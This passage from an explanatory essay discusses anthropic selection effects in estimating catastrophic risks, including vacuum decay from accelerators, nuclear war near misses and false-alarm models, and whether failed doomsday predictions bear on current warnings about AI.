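Tegmark and Bostrom applied their result to accelerators using the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. A natural rate of at most 10<sup>−9</sup> a year therefore meant an accelerator risk of at most 10<sup>−12</sup> a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

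### Kent's criticisms

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent responded within days. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), he argued that frequent catastrophes would not necessarily make most civilizations arise early. He withdrew the note two days after posting it and promised a revised version, but its main point is correct.

The factor e<sup>−t<sub>p</sub>/τ</sup> applies only if the catastrophe can also strike before a planet forms. Strangelets that consume planets one at a time can't destroy a planet before it forms, so early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers. The Earth's late formation is therefore no evidence about how often strangelets destroy planets.

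Vacuum decay is different because it would ruin the region where a planet was going to form. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom avoid most of this objection. They apply the formation-date limit to vacuum decay. For strangelets and black holes that consume only one planet at a time, they rely instead on the survival of the solar system's other planets.

Whether an accelerator risk of 10<sup>−12</sup> a year would be acceptable is a separate question. In an earlier paper about strangelets, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), Kent asked how small such a risk should be. The first version of the Brookhaven review described one limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized this, the reviewers removed such judgements and lowered their most cautious limit to about 1 in 100,000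 over ten years. A risk at that limit would still mean an expected 60,000 deaths among the 6 billion people then alive. Jaffe and colleagues said their case rested mainly on physical theory and not on these limits.

Kent proposed comparing such risks with the standards for other hazards. British rules for nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million risk per year of killing about five people. The same limit on expected deaths would keep the risk of killing everyone below about 10<sup>−15</sup> a year. If the Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, its destruction would also prevent about 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, which would lower the acceptable risk to about 10<sup>−22</sup> a year. A risk of 10<sup>−12</sup> is therefore a thousand times too high, or ten billion times too high if future lives count.

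Not everyone would accept standards this strict. One objection is that they ignore the benefits of the research, which Kent admits is partly fair. Some people he spoke to preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 10<sup>−9</sup> a year. A risk of 10<sup>−12</sup> passes easily. Kent was unpersuaded because an unavoidable danger doesn't normally justify adding an avoidable one.

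For vacuum decay at RHIC, however, we don't have to settle this, because the Brookhaven review's collision counts allow a much better comparison than the factor of 1,000. Suppose decays strike every 1.1 billion years, the shortest time that Tegmark and Bostrom's method allows at 99.9% confidence. We would then expect about 12 bubbles in our past instead of the one assumed in the Brookhaven limit. If gold-like collisions caused all of them, RHIC's risk would be about 2.5 × 10<sup>−25</sup> over ten years, or 2.5 × 10<sup>−26</sup> a year. That is about 4,000 times lower than Kent's strictest standard, and the estimate doesn't use our survival as evidence. The number of gold-like collisions is extrapolated from lower energies, so the margin is less certain than it looks from the arithmetic.

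### Using survival directly

Thomas thinks that the detour through planet formation was unnecessary. The universe has gone about 13.7 billion years without a decay reaching us, and the probability of that is e<sup>−13.7/τ</sup>. This falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5 billion years, so he takes that as a lower limit on the average time between decays. The same formula can be compared with the 2005 results at the other two levels:

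| Probability of the evidence | Limit on τ from the Earth's formation date | Limit on τ from survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 1% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 0.1% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

The two columns differ because Tegmark and Bostrom take as given that observers evolved, and calculate the probability that their planet formed so late. Thomas also counts the existence of observers as evidence. At a τ of 2.5 billion years, an observer has a 5% chance of being on a planet that formed as late as ours, but our region had only a 0.4% chance of lasting until now.

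The Earth's formation date doesn't disappear from Thomas's calculation. The full evidence is that the Earth formed after about 9.1 billion years, that observers took about another 4.5 billion, and that no decay has reached us. If f is the probability density for the time a planet takes to form and g is the density for the time observers then take to evolve, the likelihood is

$$f(9.1)\times g(4.5)\times e^{-13.7/\tau}$$

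The first two factors don't depend on τ, so only the last one matters. Tegmark and Bostrom's method in effect divides by the probability that observers would evolve before a decay. This discards evidence that decays are rare, just as the corrections to the human extinction rate did.

Which limit to use depends partly on how one reasons about one's own existence, as with any danger that all inhabited planets share. In a large enough universe, someone who follows self-sampling would compare the Earth with other observers' planets, much as Tegmark and Bostrom do, while someone who follows self-indication would use Thomas's likelihood. But the two limits differ by less than a factor of two, even at the 0.1% level.

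## Nuclear near misses and other new dangers

Vacuum decay leaves no near misses to study, but nuclear weapons have produced many. People disagree about what to learn from the fact that none led to war. The forum post *We live in the luckiest timeline* says that surviving the Cold War gives us "basically zero insight" into such risks. Armstrong disagrees in *Anthropics made easy?*, saying that our survival is obviously evidence that the Cold War was less dangerous. He admits that he had realised this only a few months earlier, and that five of the seven people he asked got it wrong.

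Armstrong thinks they were misled by the fact that anyone who discusses the Cold War today must have survived it, however dangerous it was. A follower of Carter would take that survival for granted, but it counts as evidence under both self-sampling and self-indication.

### A model of the Cold War

Jessica Taylor, another critic of the anthropic shadow, applied self-sampling and self-indication to a simple model with one inhabited world. The world has a high or low latent risk, which depends on things like people's readiness to fight and exists even if no cold war ever happens. If there is a cold war, the chance of extinction is 99% when the latent risk is high and 10% when it is low. The four combinations of high or low risk, with or without a cold war, are equally likely.

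A billion people live before the date of the cold war. Another billion live after it, unless humanity has died out. For simplicity, Taylor leaves out the people who live through it. With 100 worlds of each kind, the average numbers would be:

| Kind of world | Worlds that survive | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, cold war | 1 | 100 billion | 1 billion |
| Low risk, cold war | 90 | 100 billion | 90 billion |
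| High risk, no cold war | 100 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Low risk, no cold war | 100 | 100 billion | 100 billion |

Under self-sampling, someone who doesn't yet know when they live, or whether there was a cold war, gives high risk a probability of 50%, because half of the worlds are high-risk. Under self-indication, the probability is 43.6%, because high-risk worlds contain 301 billion of the 691 billion people.

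Suppose this person then learns that they live after a cold war. Only the surviving worlds in the first two rows are left. Half the people in each of those worlds live after the war, so under self-sampling

$$P(\text{high risk} \mid \text{after a cold war}) = \frac{\frac14\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac12}{\frac14\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac12+\frac14\times\frac{9}{10}\times\frac12} = \frac{1}{91} \approx 1.1\%$$

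Self-indication compares 1 billion people with 90 billion and also gives high risk a probability of 1/91. The two rules agree because every world that remains possible has the same population.

That figure is the ratio of the survival chances Taylor chose, 90% and 1%. If the high risk had been 50%, survival would favour low risk by only 9 to 5, as in the two-period example. The model therefore shows which way survival should move our estimate, but not how dangerous the Cold War was.

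The two rules still agree if the survival chances change, or if 5 billion people live after the war instead of 1 billion. But if further generations might follow, self-sampling adds a doomsday effect. And if very many inhabited planets share the same risk, someone whose reference class contains only people alive after a cold war would stay at 50%. That last result depends heavily on assuming that nuclear war kills everyone.

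### Wars that leave survivors

Most experts don't expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. In a 2019 post for Rethink Priorities, Luisa Rodriguez converted the results of a 2008 expert survey into annual probabilities of about 0.12% for a nuclear war that kills at least a billion people and 0.011% for one that causes human extinction. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, a post that defends the anthropic shadow, says that estimates of the death toll from an all-out war are around 70% of humanity.

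People who survived a nuclear war would find it in their history, so finding none is informative even for someone with the narrow reference class. Suppose there are very many planets, all with Taylor's high risk or all with her low risk, but that the risk is now one of war and a fraction *s* of the population survives. If the risk is high, the share of people alive afterwards who find no war in their past is

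$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,s}$$

With 30% survival this is about 3%, compared with 97% if the risk is low. The absence of a war then favours low risk by about 30 to 1:

| Share of people who survive a nuclear war | How strongly finding no war favours low risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 |
| 1% | 2 to 1 |
| 10% | 11 to 1 |
| 30% | 30 to 1 |

So the full shadow appears only if a war leaves nobody alive. Jeff Kaufman similarly says in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* that we oversample histories without a nuclear war only by the ratio of our population to the population there would have been after one.

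A defender of the anthropic shadow could narrow the reference class further, to people who think about questions like this one. A commenter on the post *Nuclear war anthropics* points out that a nuclear war would destroy universities and perhaps the internet, and guesses that a war with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many people interested in the subject. According to the table, the absence of a war would still favour low risk by 11 to 1.

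Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a further objection. If nuclear wars were frequent and people usually rebuilt afterwards, most people would be born after one. Suppose each century has a 50% chance of a nuclear war, and the population always recovers by the end of the century. After four centuries, only 1 world in 16 would never have had a war, so about 94% of people would know of one in their past. This argument would be powerful after a few peaceful centuries, but nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, which isn't long enough for several rounds of war and recovery.

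The post about the fallacy simulates 100,000 worlds with disasters that kill anywhere from 2% of the population to everyone. When populations recovered fully, the average observer's history understated the frequency of survivable disasters only slightly. When the worst disasters also slowed later growth, the average observer estimated that the most severe survivable disasters were about half as likely as they really were. But each kind of disaster had the same true frequency in every world, so this result, like the factor of 5.5 in the Toba example, measures the average error when the true rate is fixed. It doesn't show that people who don't know the rate should double their estimates.

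### Estimating the risk from false alarms

Nuclear near misses leave witnesses and documents, so analysts can count them. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses them to estimate how likely the United States or Russia is to launch missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack.

In the American system, a warning can lead to up to three levels of conference. At the first, which was held 43 to 255 times a year between 1977 and 1983, operators check the data. The second requires confirmation from another kind of sensor, and was held at most twice a year. The third brings in the president, and no false alarm is known to have reached that level. Russia had a roughly equivalent alarm in 1995, when its leaders had to decide how to respond to what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket.

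Barrett and colleagues multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that each later safeguard would fail. They treated crises separately, since leaders are more likely to believe an alarm during one, and took one crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate. They also allowed for a terrorist attack that looked like a strike by the other country. They then ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs:

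| When leaders might launch | Mean annual chance | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The wide ranges reflect how little evidence there is about the last steps. For a safeguard that has never failed in *n* trials, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every failure probability as equally likely, which gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). If leaders have faced one serious false alarm and did not launch, the estimated chance that they would launch at the next is one in three. That number comes mostly from the starting assumption. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the model leaves out many other ways for things to go wrong.

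They do not correct for selection. As a check, they note that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war would justify rejecting, with 95% confidence, any model with an annual chance above 8%. This in effect treats survival as ordinary evidence, as Thomas does.

Two of the three took a different position five years later. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) cite the 2010 anthropic shadow paper and say that allowing for selection suggests a higher probability than the historical frequency does. Taylor and Thomas reject this correction. The correction doesn't affect any number in the 2018 paper, which describes 14 ways a nuclear war could start and lists 60 historical incidents but doesn't estimate a probability.

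They are cautious partly because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented its launch. By other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm the commander, but the submarine never came close to firing.

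### Lucky escapes or working safeguards

Rodriguez asks whether near misses show that we were lucky or that false alarms rarely lead to war. She notes that many of the accidents ended when someone looked for other signs of an attack and found none. She treats this as very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

The podcast host Julia Galef raised the same problem in a 2021 conversation with Toby Ord. She would have put the chance of nuclear war at perhaps 25% in many of the near misses. Together, those chances would make the absence of a war very surprising, so she doubted her estimates. Ord agreed that such high totals suggest something has gone wrong.

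Rodriguez counts eighteen accidental close calls in the 2018 list. If each had an independent 25% chance of causing a war, the chance of getting through them all was 0.75<sup>18</sup>, or about 0.6%. If each had a 2.5% chance, it was about 63%. Surviving all eighteen therefore favours the lower estimate by about 112 to 1.

*Nuclear war anthropics* asks why Galef and Ord didn't consider a selection effect, since each 25% estimate could be right if we happen to live in one of the few worlds that survived. One reply is that if either a little luck or a lot could have saved us, we should expect that it was a little. This is right unless the evidence for each 25% estimate is strong enough to outweigh it, which is probably not the case, since experts disagree so much about single incidents.

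Another commenter on the post thinks the absence of a war is weaker evidence for someone whose family ran a shop in Washington, a likely target, than for a New Zealander. The Washingtonian would probably not exist if there had been a war, while the New Zealander probably would. The commenter concludes that the Washingtonian should also treat the New Zealander's report of the peace as biased. But this has the same problem as the prisoner and the chaplain. The two people know the same history, so it's hard to see why they should disagree about the next crisis.

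*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* offers a cruder estimate. In other fields there are about 100 close calls for every real accident. If that ratio held for nuclear war, 60 near misses would have carried a 45% chance of at least one war. The post gets a much higher figure by assuming there were many more near misses than we know about, and concludes that we live in an improbable world. But if there were hundreds more, our survival would also be evidence that each was less dangerous than the ratio implies.

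Some near misses are probably still unknown. A commenter on *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* points out that the usual release of secret documents after 25 years is an American rule, and that other countries are less open. This secrecy would make the record incomplete even if nuclear war threatened no one's existence, so it isn't an anthropic shadow. It also affects the count of near misses much more than the count of nuclear wars, which would be hard to keep secret.

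### Eighty years is a short record

Even with a complete record and no selection effect, 80 years would tell us little about a small annual risk:

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 80 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%. But it favours 0.1% over 1% by only about 2 to 1, and those two risks imply very different futures. The same would be true of a machine that nobody's existence depended on, if it had run for 80 years without a fault.

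How tightly survival limits the estimated risk of extinction depends heavily on the length of the record. By the weaker of the two standards used for the 2019 limits on natural extinction, 200,000 years of survival put the annual risk below 1 in 87,000. By the same standard, 80 years with nuclear weapons would show only that the annual risk of extinction from them is below about 1 in 35.

Wars also vary enormously in size, so a quiet period is even less informative about the worst of them. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) warns that a single extreme event can greatly change an estimate of how likely such events are. Its analysis of historical war deaths ignores survivorship bias because it considers the chance of a conflict that affected all of humanity negligible before 1960. It says this chance has since risen considerably, largely because of nuclear weapons.

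### Dangers our ancestors never faced

Our long record of survival doesn't help us estimate the risk from new dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* applies its limits only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the past few hundred thousand years, and offers no similar guarantee for nuclear or biological warfare. Some dangers are only partly new. For example, a disease can arise naturally, but modern technology can help it spread much further than it would have in the past.

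Correcting for selection wouldn't fill this gap, since early humans' survival provides almost no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons. If anything, the 2019 limits suggest that natural hazards account for less of the total risk than people might have thought.

We can learn about a new danger from the Cold War if the two have causes in common. In Taylor's model, the latent risk depends partly on human nature, so surviving one confrontation is some evidence about others. But conditions can change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the absence of war between the great powers in the Cold War does not show that the risk was low, and notes that leaders managed to de-escalate under great pressure. It predicts that autonomous weapons and shorter decision times will make escalation somewhat more likely, though it says AI might also help leaders manage a crisis. If peace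 depended on leaders having time to check for mistakes, that peace is weaker evidence about a future in which they have less time.

### Failed predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't happened. The political scientist Ryan Briggs cited this record as a reason to doubt current warnings about AI, which he thought closely resembled religious prophecies. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds that doomsday preachers "may be great at their job", because nobody can look back on a prediction of extinction that came true, an effect known as the anthropic shadow.

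Crisford challenged this in the comments with a version of his blue and green skies example, in which any head from a biased coin may turn a blue tile red. As with the sky, people whose tile is still blue needn't adjust their estimates. The post's author replied that an assassin who killed everyone about to get too many heads would bias the survivors' estimates. Crisford asked why finding yourself alive should affect your estimate differently from finding that your tile is blue. The author answered that people can see a red tile but can't observe their own death. Crisford accepted that difference but couldn't see why it should change the answer.

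If Crisford is right, failed predictions are mainly evidence about how reliable the people who made them were. Suppose people have made 20 separate predictions of extinction by a certain date. If each had a 50% chance of being right, the chance of all 20 failing was about one in a million. If each had a 1% chance, it was 82%. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who makes such predictions with confidence, but it does little to discredit a warning that there is a 1% chance of disaster.

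The record of past warnings is stronger evidence about a new warning if the new one rests on similar reasoning. A failed prophecy based on scripture is weak evidence about a forecast based on the number of false alarms in a radar system. Briggs agreed with the author about anthropic reasoning, but said his main point had been that warnings about AI resemble messianic prophecy. That resemblance might be a reason to look harder at the arguments for a warning, but it can't show that they are wrong.

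The anthropic shadow wouldn't excuse every failed prediction of doom anyway. The post's author suggested in the comments that most people who expect God to end the world probably mean that it would end in every possible world. If so, even one world that survives past the predicted date proves them wrong. Many failed predictions were also of disasters, such as mass famine, that plenty of people would have survived to confirm.
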